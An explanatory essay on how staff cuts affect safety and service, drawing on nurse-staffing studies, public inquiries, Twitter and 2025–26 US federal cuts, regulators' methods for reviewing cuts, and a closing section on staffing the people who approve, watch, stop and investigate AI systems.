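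Planted faults give people something to find, and managers can give feedback on them because they already know the right answers. Airport scanners insert fake threats into images of baggage because real ones are rare. A manager needs many planted faults to judge one person fairly. Someone who finds 16 out of 20 might have a true detection rate of 56 to 94 per cent, while for someone who finds 80 out of 100 the range is 71 to 87 per cent. Staff should know that planted faults exist, but not when to expect them. Bunn notes that guards at nuclear sites know when an exercise is taking place, so an exercise may hide the shirking that a manager wants to measure. In medicine, planted faults belong in simulations, where they cannot reach a patient.

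None of this helps if a checker who finds an error cannot get anyone to act on it. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), double checks caught more planted errors than single checks, but some nurses who raised a concern dropped it after their colleague reassured them. Zhao and colleagues add that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior one. The rule should therefore let either checker stop the work, and should name a third person to settle the disagreement, preferably without knowing who gave which answer. On a night shift that person may be asleep at home, so the rule also has to specify who decides then and how long the patient can safely wait.

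## What staff cuts have done in companies and public services

Experiments on teams usually last minutes or hours, while an employer may work with fewer staff for years after a cut. Records of real cuts cover that longer period. But the employers that cut staff are not chosen at random, so it is harder than in an experiment to tell what the cuts caused.

### The case for cutting

The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimated in *Potential Savings from Shrinking the Federal Workforce* that cutting US federal civilian staff by 10 per cent would save about $350 billion over ten years, provided that spending falls to match and stays down. According to Columbia Gorge News, Chris Edwards of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, estimated that the actual cuts of 2025 saved about $41 billion a year. The workforce had shrunk by about 256,000, which works out at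 roughly $160,000 a year per post. Anyone defending one of those posts has to show that it did more good than the same money would do elsewhere.

Having fewer people also means fewer handovers. A case that passes through five offices waits in five queues, and each office can lose a detail. Cutting a team from eight people to five reduces the number of pairs who may need to keep each other informed from 28 to ten. Responsibility can also become clearer, which matters because people who share a job may do it less carefully, as some did in Cymek's control room.

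Some jobs are no longer needed. Airliners stopped carrying radio operators because better equipment made the job unnecessary, and flights that operate safely without one do not prompt inquiries.

William Lawless of Paine College argues in *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams* (2019) that redundant members make a team worse. He says the best size for a team is the smallest number of people who can complete its mission. In his view, extra members weaken the links between the others and use energy that should go into the work. In his best-known comparison, Exxon and the Chinese oil company Sinopec produced about the same amount of oil in 2017, but Exxon had about one-eighth as many employees. Lawless also found that freer countries had smaller armed forces, and that redundancy went together with corruption, which suggests that some surplus jobs may be payoffs. Lawless, Moskowitz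 and Doctor repeat the claim in *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams* (2023) and give free riding as one example of the harm.

The point about payoffs is plausible, because a state company can hand out jobs as favours. The headcounts are weaker evidence. Sinopec also refines oil and runs a large chain of filling stations, so its headcount includes people who don't produce crude oil. A company that relies on contractors also looks leaner than one that employs the same people directly. In the military comparison, Lawless measured how many people served but not how well they fought, and a country with a hostile neighbour may need a large army regardless of how free it is.

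High output per worker in ordinary times also does not show whether an oil rig has enough people to put out a fire. Lawless's rule could still be right if the mission includes fighting fires, but then the people who seem idle on most days are not redundant in his sense.

### Profits after downsizing

Geoffrey Love and Nitin Nohria's *Reducing Slack* (2005) examined job cuts at the 100 largest American industrial firms between 1977 and 1993. Performance was more likely to improve when a firm had a lot of slack to begin with, when it cut jobs before its results got worse, and when the cuts were part of a broader reorganisation.

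In *Dumb and Dumber* (2008), James Guthrie and Deepak Datta studied 122 firms that had cut jobs and found that the cuts tended to be followed by lower profits. This pattern was strongest in industries that were growing fast, spent heavily on research, or depended more on people than on equipment.

The two results are reasonably consistent. A steelmaker with three layers of surplus managers can lose one layer and keep making steel, but a drug company that loses its chemists also loses what they knew. However, firms often cut jobs because they expect trouble, in which case profits might have fallen anyway. Researchers can adjust for a firm's past results, but not for what its managers privately expected. A few years of profit data also rarely cover a disaster that happens once in 40 years, so neither study measures how well the remaining staff would cope with one.

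### Nurse staffing and deaths

Hospitals provide stronger evidence, because there are many of them, they do similar work and they record deaths. Linda Aiken and colleagues (2014), in *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries*, compared 300 hospitals. They combined a survey of about 26,500 nurses with the records of more than 420,000 patients aged 50 or over who had common operations. For each extra patient per nurse, the odds of a patient dying within 30 days of admission were about 7 per cent higher (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 11 per cent).

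If 1.3 per cent of such patients die, a 7 per cent increase means about one more death for every 1,100 patients. A ward manager could not detect that in the ward's own figures, so hospital managers could cut nurses, see no change and honestly conclude that the cut was harmless.

Aiken and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and type of operation, and for hospital features such as size. Hospitals with more nurses may still have had better surgeons or newer equipment, and a comparison at one point in time cannot fully separate the effects of these from the effect of having more nurses.

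Matthew McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) came closer to an experiment in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality, readmissions, and length of stay*. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland set a minimum of one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night on many wards. The rule covered 27 of the 55 hospitals in the study. Over two years, the odds of death fell by 11 per cent in those hospitals and rose by an estimated 7 per cent in the others, though the rise could be due to chance. Where workloads fell by one patient per nurse, the odds of death were about 7 per cent lower, close to the European figure.

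The state did not choose the hospitals at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. The study also measured the effect of adding nurses, and the harm from removing them may not equal the benefit of adding them. Still, two studies with different designs, on two continents, had nearly the same result. McHugh and colleagues also estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice as much as the extra nurses cost.

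### Why inquiries find so many bad cuts

The nursing researchers included hospitals where nothing unusual had happened, whereas a public inquiry begins because something went wrong. Suppose 1,000 organisations cut staff. Thirty of them would have had a serious failure anyway, and the cuts cause ten more. Investigators examine 40 failures and find a recent staff cut before every one, although in 30 of them the cut made no difference. The other 960 organisations get no inquiry. Some of them saved money without causing harm, and others have not yet faced an emergency that they now have too few staff to handle.

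Counting inquiries into failures after staff cuts cannot show how dangerous the cuts are, because the count leaves out the failure rate among similar organisations that did not cut. A single inquiry can still be useful if the investigators work out what the missing person or check would have done and whether that would have stopped the failure.

### Walkerton, Boeing and the Washington collision

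In May 2000, bacteria from farm manure got into a well that supplied Walkerton, a small town in Ontario. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. According to The Environment Report, Dennis O'Connor, the judge who led the Walkerton Inquiry, found that the brothers who ran the town's water utility had failed to monitor the water properly and then assured health officials that it was safe.

The province had also cut its environment ministry's staff by more than 30 per cent in the years before the outbreak. O'Connor found that having fewer inspectors made the ministry less likely to notice the utility's bad practices or require an automatic chlorine monitor, which would have prevented the outbreak. But inspectors had already missed the problem in 1991 and 1995, before the deepest cuts.

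The second, more direct effect was the loss of a backup route for warnings. In 1996 the province stopped testing water for towns, but it did not require private laboratories to report bad results to health officials. When a private laboratory found contamination in Walkerton's water, it told only the utility, whose manager hid the result. O'Connor concluded that health officials would have warned residents about two days sooner if the laboratory had also told them, and that hundreds of people would not have fallen ill.

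In the Walkerton Inquiry, O'Connor also examined low morale in the ministry, the restructuring of local government and several other policies, and found that they had at most a remote connection with the outbreak. CUPE, a Canadian public employees' union, called budget cuts and weak regulation the principal factors in the failure to prevent the outbreak. That summary gives the operators a smaller role than O'Connor did.

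The effect of staff cuts at Boeing is harder to judge. In 2019 the Seattle Times reported that the company planned to cut about 900 quality inspectors over two years and have mechanics check more of their own work. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 in flight, and many people linked the accident to the planned cuts.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, traced the failure to four missing bolts. Workers had opened the panel at the factory to repair some rivets, and nobody created the record that Boeing's rules required. Without it, nobody knew that the panel needed an inspection after it was closed, and extra inspectors would not have helped unless they knew this. The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and did not name the planned cut in inspectors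 as the cause. Boeing said that by 2024 it employed 20 per cent more inspectors than in 2019.

A shortage of experience probably mattered more. Only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team had opened such a panel before, and that person was on holiday at the time. A chart of which workers had done which tasks would have shown that only one person had this experience.

An airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people on board. One controller was handling both helicopters and local airline traffic, jobs the tower usually split between two people. A leaked early report described the staffing as "not normal", according to Flying's *Abnormal ATC Staffing Conditions in Tower During D.C. Midair*.

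In its final findings, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB first cites a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and the Federal Aviation Administration's failure to act on warnings about it. It also says the air traffic system relied too much on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. The NTSB lists the combined position further down, but still as a cause. High workload led the tower team to lose track of the situation, put tasks in the wrong order and give neither crew a safety alert. The contributing factors include a volume of arrivals that regularly strained the tower's staff.

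The NTSB does not cite a staff cut. The large federal departures of 2025 cannot explain the collision, which happened before them, nine days after President Trump took office. But combining two positions had the same effect on the controller as losing a colleague. A tower can combine positions on any evening without changing its headcount, so annual staffing figures would not show it.

According to the NTSB's *ATC Human Performance Presentation* (2026), the tower's procedures gave supervisors making that decision no tool for judging risks as they arose. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), from the airline pilots' union ALPA, notes that traffic grew in the minutes before the collision. The NTSB now wants towers to record each time they combine another position with local control, and why.

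### Twitter kept running

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. He told the BBC the following April that he had cut its staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. The site kept running, although many former employees had expected it to collapse within weeks. This is strong evidence that the company did not need 8,000 people to keep the service online. Outsiders have watched few other successful cuts closely enough to record them.

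After cutting staff, Twitter had at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022, the New York Times reported, citing counts by the internet monitor NetBlocks. The next month, a faulty change stopped links and images from working for many users. Twitter had assigned only one engineer to the project behind that change, according to the newsletter Platformer.

Musk also emptied one of Twitter's main data centres at the end of 2022. He later told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that this was a mistake. He had heard that the data centres could replace each other, but the software contained about 70,000 direct references to the one he had closed, so the others could not fully replace it. The people who might have known this may already have left.

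Work that users notice less also suffered. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported in 2024 that the company had cut its trust and safety engineers from 279 to 55. The company was taking 20 per cent longer to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75 per cent longer to respond to reports of hateful private messages.

Twitter could absorb such failures because most of them were cheap and easy to reverse. If posts fail to load for an hour, the company loses some advertising revenue and engineers restore the old software. A water utility or a control tower cannot undo its mistakes this way. Musk's experience is therefore most useful to employers whose failures are visible, brief and repairable, and who can risk finding out by experiment which jobs they needed.

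### The US federal cuts of 2025 and 2026

The US government made similar cuts in services that are harder to repair. From January 2025 the administration froze hiring, laid people off, and offered staff months of paid leave if they agreed to resign. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon's cuts were meant to "streamline the Federal workforce", according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

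Published totals for the US federal workforce cuts differ. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, collected figures from 22 large agencies for *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (GAO, 2026). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, keeps a running count in *Workforce Changes*. American University's *Safeguarding US Federal Workforce* (2026) gives an earlier OPM breakdown. *‘Dumbsizing’* (Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh, 2026), a critical account of the cuts, also uses OPM data.

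| Source | Period | Left | Hired | Net fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 22 agencies | 2025 | nearly 378,000 | about 127,000 | nearly 256,000 |
| American University, citing OPM | 2025 | 322,000 | 102,000 | 219,000 |
| Moynihan and colleagues | January 2025 to August 2026 | – | – | about 280,000 |
| OPM running count | 20 January 2025 to September 2026 | – | – | 258,108 |

The federal workforce shrank by roughly a tenth according to all the sources, though they cover different periods and may not count the same employees, and OPM's latest count lacks some Defense Department data. Losses ranged from about 1 per cent at the Department of Homeland Security to more than 45 per cent at the Department of Education.

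Only 24,000 of the 322,000 departures in OPM's breakdown were involuntary. More than 141,000 people took the offer of paid leave followed by resignation. Moynihan and colleagues argue that many of these resignations were not truly voluntary, because OPM had warned staff that most agencies would probably shrink. They add that people with the most marketable skills were the most likely to leave. Even so, the people who left largely decided which posts became vacant, and they had no reason to consider whether a colleague could do their work.

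The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which responds to disasters, lost more than 4,300 people, about 17 per cent of its staff, in the 2025 fiscal year. According to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026), the agency usually had 95 to 100 senior executives, and 58 of them left in under twelve months, compared with about 13 in a normal year. Neither FEMA nor its parent department had assessed whether the resignation offers would help or hinder FEMA's work.

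FEMA planned to fill staffing gaps with volunteers from other agencies. It expected about 240 for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 a year earlier. The agencies that lend the volunteers had also lost staff. This was a common-cause failure across government, because the same policy weakened both FEMA and its backup.

FEMA was short of staff before the 2025 cuts, by about 35 per cent at the start of the 2022 fiscal year. In November 2024, after two hurricanes, only 4 per cent of its disaster workforce was available to deploy. In July 2025, after many of the departures had begun, the figure was 15 per cent. Comparing FEMA with a fully staffed agency would therefore overstate the effect of the cuts.

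### Cutting people and then asking them back

Some agencies reversed their cuts. In March 2025 the Department of Education put about half of the 575 people in its civil rights office on paid leave, and it called them back in December. GAO's *Department of Education* (2026) calculated that the department had spent between $28.5 million and $38 million on their pay and benefits while they were not working. Officials said the office had kept up without them.

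The office received more than 9,000 complaints between March and September and resolved over 7,000, dismissing about 90 per cent of those it resolved. Many complaints may deserve dismissal, so without the usual dismissal rate it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the smaller staff examined them less carefully. The number resolved does not settle the question, because a carelessly dismissed complaint also counts as resolved.

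*Rehired researchers, restored contracts* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a similar reversal at the department's research institute, which also had to restore contracts it had cancelled. In early 2026 FEMA declined to keep 152 of 778 disaster workers whose terms were ending, and by May it was offering new appointments to people it had dropped in January. *Cut first, measure later* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the State Department was still spending $3.2 million every two weeks on leave for people it had given layoff notices in 2025.

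These reversals had different causes. Courts blocked the Education layoffs, so recalling staff does not prove that the department needed them. Moynihan and colleagues cite an estimate that the government paid people over $10 billion not to work, or about three months of the savings that Edwards estimated. The policy is still worthwhile if those savings last and services do not get worse.

The agencies seldom checked whether they could maintain services after the cuts. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the Defense Department shed over 78,000 civilian employees, about 10 per cent, without consistently analysing the effects. The law requires such an analysis before a reduction, and the department had neglected it in earlier years too. The Niskanen Center's *From Gore to DOGE* reports that the Clinton administration also made cuts first in the 1990s. It had meant to reform programmes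 and then remove the posts that the reforms made unnecessary, but the reforms stalled and the number of posts became the target.

Auditors have found some damage in the services they have examined. Housing organisations told GAO that they had more trouble reaching staff at the housing department (Newhouse, *HUD’s staffing cuts hurt certain housing services, watchdog finds*, 2026). The tax agency missed its hiring goals for the 2026 filing season and moved hundreds of employees from other work to cover the gaps (Newhouse, *IRS missed hiring goals for 2026 tax season*, 2026). Service still suffered, and the moves delayed those employees' usual work.

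Auditors usually look where somebody has complained, which makes the damage from staff cuts seem more widespread than it is. But they will also miss some harm, because they have lost staff themselves and are producing fewer reports. The average Cabinet department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has lost 19 per cent of its staff since the end of 2024, according to Newhouse's *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (2026). Nobody knows which of these two biases is larger.

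### A helpline between disasters

A staffing cut at FEMA's telephone helpline for disaster survivors comes close to a test of slack. Early in 2025, when calls from the previous autumn's hurricanes had died down, FEMA roughly halved the extra staff and contractors it keeps for surges. The cut would have looked like good management on an ordinary spring day, and officials told GAO that it let the agency concentrate on a record number of earlier disasters.

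Sudden floods in Texas on 4 July killed more than 130 people. Frank (2026), in *FEMA said it answered the phone during the Texas floods*, compares calls to FEMA after the floods with those after earlier disasters.

| Disaster | Average calls a day | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Three hurricanes, 2017 | 75,000 | 47% |
| Hurricanes Helene and Milton, 2024 | 85,000 | 41% |
| Texas floods, July 2025 | 8,843 | 58% |

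During the floods, the helpline received about a tenth as many calls a day as in 2024 and missed a larger share of them. In 2024 it answered an average of about 50,000 calls a day, more than five times the total it received during the floods. At the peak in July, callers who got through had waited about an hour.

FEMA officials blamed the reduction in surge support, which is better evidence of cause than timing alone. But the reduction does not explain the whole drop, because FEMA halved its surge support but answered over 90 per cent fewer calls a day than in 2024. The floods also came with almost no warning, whereas hurricanes give days of warning and keep the telephones busy for weeks, which leaves time to bring in more people. The New York Times reported that some call-centre contracts lapsed the day after the floods began and were not renewed for five days, an account the homeland security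 secretary called false.

FEMA's head at the time told Congress that the agency had answered the "vast majority" of calls. A spokesperson later said he meant calls from people registering for aid, which FEMA prioritised. The agency said it had answered 82.1 per cent of those calls on 7 July, three days into the disaster, but it missed 84.1 per cent of all calls that day. Both figures can be true only if fewer than one call in five came from somebody registering. FEMA has not said how many did. Some people rang several times, so the number of missed calls overstates the number of people who never got through.

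FEMA cut the helpline's spare capacity just after a surge had ended, when it looked least useful. If the agency had kept a reserve under contract that could return within a day, it might have saved most of the money and still answered calls in July.

### Hiring again after replacing people with AI

The evidence is thinner for companies that cut staff because of AI. Orgvue, a company that sells workforce-planning software, surveyed more than 1,000 senior managers in 2025. Thirty-nine per cent said they had made employees redundant because of AI, and 55 per cent of those, about a fifth of all the managers surveyed, admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. They may have cut too many people or just the wrong ones, and it is not clear from the survey answer whether the companies hired anyone back.

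In 2025, Visier, which sells software for managing staff, analysed payroll records for 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5 per cent of people who had been laid off later returned to the same employer. The records do not separate AI-led layoffs from others. They also don't show cases where a company regretted a cut but hired someone new, perhaps more cheaply or in another country, so regret could be common even if few people are rehired.

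In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank in Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system, which it said had reduced calls. The staff union said calls were rising and team leaders were having to answer them. In August the bank apologised, said it had not considered everything relevant, and offered the workers their jobs back.

Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2026, which can do more of this work, so later cuts may turn out better. A more capable system handles more routine calls, but it does not automatically replace what the removed staff provided when something went wrong. If the voice system fails, every customer it was serving will want a person at the same time, and the bank will need enough trained staff to answer them.

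## How to review a proposed staff cut before making it

Commonwealth Bank was able to withdraw its job cuts within weeks. At a chemical or nuclear plant, a bad cut could kill people before anyone reversed it, so these plants formally review proposed cuts first. The main exercise in these reviews would also work in an office. Reviewers choose a bad day and write down, minute by minute, who would have to do what.

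### What three regulators ask for

Around 2000, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), noticed that chemical plants were shrinking their operating teams. Some did so without considering the effect on safety, according to the Energy Institute's later user guide, *Safe staffing arrangements*. HSE paid for a method of judging such cuts. Brabazon and Conlin (2001) describe it in full in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*.

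Reviewers take one dangerous event at a time and answer yes-or-no questions about whether the team could detect it, diagnose it and make the plant safe in time. The first question in one set is whether the control room operator ever leaves the room. If so, the reviewers ask how long the longest absence is, whether an accident could become unstoppable in that time, and what happens if the operator falls over outside. They then grade factors such as training and fatigue on a dozen "ladders" that run from poor to best practice. Brabazon and Conlin chose not to add the grades into a score because strength in one area could hide weakness in another.

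The review shows whether a team is too small, but not what size it should be. A plant that fails the review may be able to pass without hiring anyone, by moving tasks between people or improving its controls. HSE's *Human factors* guidance lists the method as essential for assessing staffing before and after a change. *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and O'Meara, 2004) describes its use at an Australian plant where an explosion killed two workers in 1998.

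There is little evidence on whether the method prevents accidents. The original trials took place at two companies and covered only a sample of events. Brabazon and Conlin judged from the trials that managers would struggle to manipulate the result, but one person at an industry seminar called the method very subjective.

British nuclear sites have a legal duty to control staff cuts. Condition 36 of the site licence requires them to have enough people and money to operate safely, and to control any organisational change that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can order a site to halt a change. ONR expects sites to presume that every post affects safety unless they can show otherwise. They must then classify each change by the harm it could do if planned or carried out badly, ignoring any precautions they intend to take. The most serious changes need ONR's agreement.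 The next category needs at least 20 working days' notice, and minor changes go into a register that inspectors can sample.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a minimum number of licensed operators per shift after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A plant with one working reactor needs four. In NUREG-1791 (2005), its guide to judging requests for smaller crews, the NRC explains that the minimum is enough people to run the plant safely, "plus one more, in case something happens to one of them". A company that wants fewer operators must supply the evidence, most importantly a performance test of the proposed crew.

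Owners of some new types of reactor can now propose their own minimum staffing. NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) adapts the same review for them, since the old numbers could be too high or too low for a new design. It also cites the case of NuScale, a reactor company that wanted to do without the engineer who traditionally advises operators during emergencies. The NRC's staff supported this after examining a control room test and an analysis of the operators' tasks, partly because the crew would have ample time to call for help.

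### Choose a bad day and write the timeline

The reviewers first use the site's hazard studies and incident reports to list failures that could really happen. Brabazon and Conlin want the list to include the event with the worst consequences and the one that gives operators the most work. These may be different events. For each event, the reviewers write down where everyone is when it starts, who could come to help, and anything that affects the time available, such as the size of a leak. If fewer people work at night, they repeat the exercise for a night shift.

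The review has to include people who do the job now. In the HSE trials, employees who had left the control room a few years earlier said they were no longer close enough to the work to answer the questions. Asking people to review the loss of their own posts is awkward, and they may exaggerate what the posts involve. An independent person should therefore lead the review, include operators from several shifts, and check their estimates against records of past incidents.

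Suppose a chemical plant's control room team has four people on every shift: a supervisor, a reactor operator, a distillation column operator, and an outside operator. The company wants to remove the column operator and have the reactor operator watch both sets of screens. The event that creates the most work is a loss of cooling water, and the reviewers imagine it happening at 3 am on a Sunday. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

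| Task | Time needed | Must finish by | Four people | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | 2 minutes | Minute 3 | Reactor operator, 0–2 | Reactor operator, 0–2 |
| Shut down the reactor | 6 minutes | Minute 10 | Reactor operator, 2–8 | Reactor operator, 2–8 |
| Make the column safe | 5 minutes | Minute 10 | Column operator, 2–7 | Supervisor, 6–11 |
| Sound the alarm and call the fire service | 4 minutes | Minute 6 | Supervisor, 2–6 | Supervisor, 2–6 |
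| Close a valve outside | 8 minutes | Minute 12 | Outside operator, 2–10 | Outside operator, 2–10 |

With three people, the supervisor has to both make the calls and work on the column at minute 2. If the calls come first, the column is safe a minute too late, and if the column comes first, the fire service is alerted five minutes too late. The reviewers can have the guard at the gatehouse make the calls instead. The supervisor then starts on the column at minute 2 and finishes at minute 7, as the column operator would have done.

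The smaller team now passes on paper, but it has less spare capacity. With four people, both the supervisor and the column operator are free after minute 7, so one can go outside if the outside operator stops answering the radio. With three, the supervisor has to choose between searching and watching the plant. The NRC also warns that a senior operator who takes over the controls may lose sight of the overall situation.

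The times are uncertain too. The NRC asks companies for the spread of times a task can take, or at least a typical minimum and maximum. A supervisor who rarely runs the column might need nine minutes instead of five, and would finish at minute 11.

### Find out what only one person can do

A skills grid for each shift shows which tasks depend on one person. Suppose two of the plant's five shift supervisors have never run the column. On their shifts, only the reactor operator would be able to run it, and that operator is busy until minute 8. The company would have to train those supervisors before removing anyone. ONR's *LC 36*, an inspection guide from April 2026, makes the similar point that filling every post is not enough if some of the people in those posts cannot realistically do the job.

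A timeline includes only the tasks that people remember to mention, but a planned absence can uncover others. US bank regulators advise banks to make employees in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks off each year while somebody else does their work. This is meant to expose fraud, because many frauds come to light when the thief cannot keep altering the records. A manager can use the same arrangement to see which tasks stop, provided the absent person does not answer messages.

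A planned absence makes the team seem to cope better than it would after the cut, because people can finish urgent work before they leave and choose a quiet fortnight. It also misses rare duties, since a task that comes up once a year has only about a 4 per cent chance of falling in a particular fortnight. The manager should therefore go through a full year of the person's calendar as well.

An unannounced drill gives staff no chance to prepare. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to repair any damage. One of Google's disaster exercises simulated an earthquake that cut off the company's headquarters, so other offices had to cope without the staff there. A chemical plant cannot safely switch off its cooling water as a test, but a trainer can send one person out of a simulator session without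 warning.

### Test the smaller team

The company should set the pass mark before the test, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. The NRC's examples of pass marks include starting a task within 60 seconds of an event, taking no more than 10 per cent longer than normal, and omitting no actions. Brabazon and Conlin want reviewers to consider what failure rate they can tolerate, such as 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 5. They also warn against overconfidence, because failing no more than once in 1,000 attempts is exceptional for people doing complex tasks.

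The test needs the plant's own equipment or a close copy. In nuclear simulator experiments that Brabazon and Conlin review, larger crews seemed more effective with conventional instruments, but an extra person added little when the displays already combined the information. The crews should be typical, including newer staff and people at the end of a night shift. A company without a simulator can time crews as they walk through the tasks, although this leaves out the stress and the competing alarms.

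Suppose the chemical company runs the cooling failure 20 times with four people and 20 times with three. The larger team misses a deadline once and the smaller team four times. If the company had decided to tolerate one miss in ten, the proposal fails and goes back for changes. If it had decided to tolerate one in five, the proposal just passes, and the company can then compare costs.

### A decision that could go either way

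Staffing one position around the clock takes about five employees at $120,000 each, so the cut saves $600,000 a year. Training the supervisors and paying the gatehouse for its extra duty cost $100,000, which leaves $500,000.

The company expects to lose cooling water about once in 20 years, a 5 per cent chance each year. In the test, the smaller team was 15 percentage points more likely to miss a deadline. The cut therefore adds 0.75 percentage points to the yearly chance of a missed deadline (0.05 × 0.15). By the break-even calculation, the cut pays only if a missed deadline costs less than about $67 million ($500,000 ÷ 0.0075).

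If the gas stays on the site, a missed deadline would cost $40 million in damage and lost production. If the wind carries it to nearby houses, it would cost $150 million, including compensation for injuries. The wind blows that way a quarter of the time, so the average loss is $67.5 million, almost exactly the break-even figure.

| What changes | Break-even loss | Decision at an average loss of $67.5 million |
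|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails once in 25 years | $83 million | Cut |
| Cooling fails once in 15 years | $50 million | Keep the fourth person |
| Smaller team is 5 points more likely to miss a deadline | $200 million | Cut |
| Smaller team is 37 points more likely to miss a deadline | $27 million | Keep the fourth person |

The test result is the least reliable number. With 20 runs for each team, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in missed deadlines extends from 7 percentage points fewer for the smaller team to 37 points more. More simulator runs would cost far less than wrongly making or rejecting the cut.

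On these numbers, a British company should keep the fourth person, because the cost and benefit are nearly equal and British law expects employers to reduce a risk to people unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An automatic shutdown for the column could change that decision. If it cost $100,000 a year and reduced the difference between the teams to 5 points, the break-even loss would rise to $160 million, and the company could reasonably remove the post.

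### What a quiet year cannot show

The company would learn little by making the cut and treating the first year as a trial. If the yearly chance of losing cooling water is 5 per cent, there is a 95 per cent chance that the year will pass without a loss, however badly three people would cope with one. Even if the cut led to poorer maintenance and doubled the risk to 10 per cent, nine years in ten would still pass without a loss. A manager who initially thought it equally likely that the cut had doubled the risk or left it unchanged should, after a year without a loss, lower the probability that it had doubled only from 50 per cent to about 49.

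A trial is still useful for measuring everyday strain. ONR recommends watching for signs such as overtime, maintenance backlogs and unfinished training, which appear long before accident figures change. Brabazon and Conlin recommend repeating the assessment within six months. By then reviewers can replace estimates with recorded times and test people who are used to working in the smaller team.

Before the cut, the company should write down what would make it restore the post and who would decide. For example, it might restore the post if overtime stays above 10 per cent for two months, or if any crew misses a deadline in two consecutive drills. Managers who set these limits after the cut will be tempted to explain away bad figures.

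The company also has to be able to reverse the cut. Where the consequences could be severe, ONR suggests keeping that ability for a suitable period. The chemical company could move its column operators to other jobs on the site for a year and give them a few shifts a month in the control room to keep their skills current. This delays part of the saving, but hiring and training new operators could take longer than is safe.

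### How people misuse these reviews

A manager who wants to protect a post can always imagine a disaster in which its holder is essential. Reviewers can limit this by agreeing on the list of events before anyone sees the results, and by asking for a plausible cause and a rough frequency for each event. The manager should then have to name the task, the minute when it is due and the reason nobody else could do it. If a post has no such task in any of the timelines, the manager has to justify the salary by the holder's everyday work.

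Some of the regulators' rules could protect unnecessary posts if other employers copied them. ONR's presumption that every post affects safety makes sense at a reactor, but it would make it hard for a marketing department to change anything. Brabazon and Conlin advise that no change should lower a plant's rating, which could stop a very generously staffed plant from moving any closer to the acceptable minimum.

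Reviewers who favour a cut can get the answer they want by testing the reduced staffing on a weekday morning, when the best crew is on duty and managers are nearby. They may also point out that accident reports seldom blame staffing. Brabazon and Conlin suggest this is partly because investigators take the number of staff as given and look for other causes, such as a missed alarm, without asking whether another person would have noticed it.

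A company can also hide a large cut by making it in stages. The Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a British industry guide, calls this "salami slicing". If a control room goes from six people to three, one at a time, each cut may pass review because the reviewers compare the new team only with the previous one. British nuclear sites keep a "nuclear baseline", a record of the people and skills they need for safety, and compare proposed changes with it. But they update the baseline after each change, so reviewers should keep the older versions and add up the cuts since the last full test.

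People can use the work involved as an excuse to skip the review. At the pace Brabazon and Conlin estimate, each member of a group of eight would need about 16 hours to assess six events and a dozen ladders. That is reasonable for a cut that saves $600,000 a year. For one post in a small office, three colleagues could spend an afternoon writing a timeline of the worst day they remember, then see how they manage when the person in that post next goes on leave.

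## How to staff human oversight of AI systems

A manager can also use the minute-by-minute timeline from a staffing review for people who oversee an AI system, after separating their four jobs: approving actions before the system takes them, watching and stepping in, stopping the system altogether, and investigating afterwards. One person may do all four on a quiet day. For each job, the manager should ask what happens if the person doing it is absent, overloaded or wrong.

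| Job | Holder absent | Holder overloaded | Holder wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | Requests wait, or go through unread | The queue grows, or reviewers skim | A harmful action goes ahead, or a useful one does not |
| Watching and stepping in | Nobody notices a problem that the system does not report | Warnings go unread | A correction makes things worse |
| Stopping the system | It runs until someone with authority turns up | The decision comes late, because the same person is also looking for the fault | A dangerous system stays on, or people lose a service they depend on |
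| Investigating afterwards | The same fault returns | Only the worst incidents get attention | The organisation fixes the wrong thing |

Requests for approval form a queue, so there must be enough people to handle them or a way to reduce their number. Watching needs someone with few other tasks, because a watcher who also approves requests will stop watching when the queue grows. Investigating can usually wait a day, and investigators know the system, so they make good reserve reviewers.

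Someone with the authority to stop the system has to be available at any hour. If only one person has that authority and is reachable 95 per cent of the time, nobody can stop the system for 438 hours a year. Adding a deputy who is equally reachable, and whose absences are unrelated to the first person's, reduces that time to 22 hours if either can act alone. If both must agree, the time rises to 854 hours, because either one's absence prevents a stop. Either person should therefore be able to stop the system alone, but restarting it should require both.

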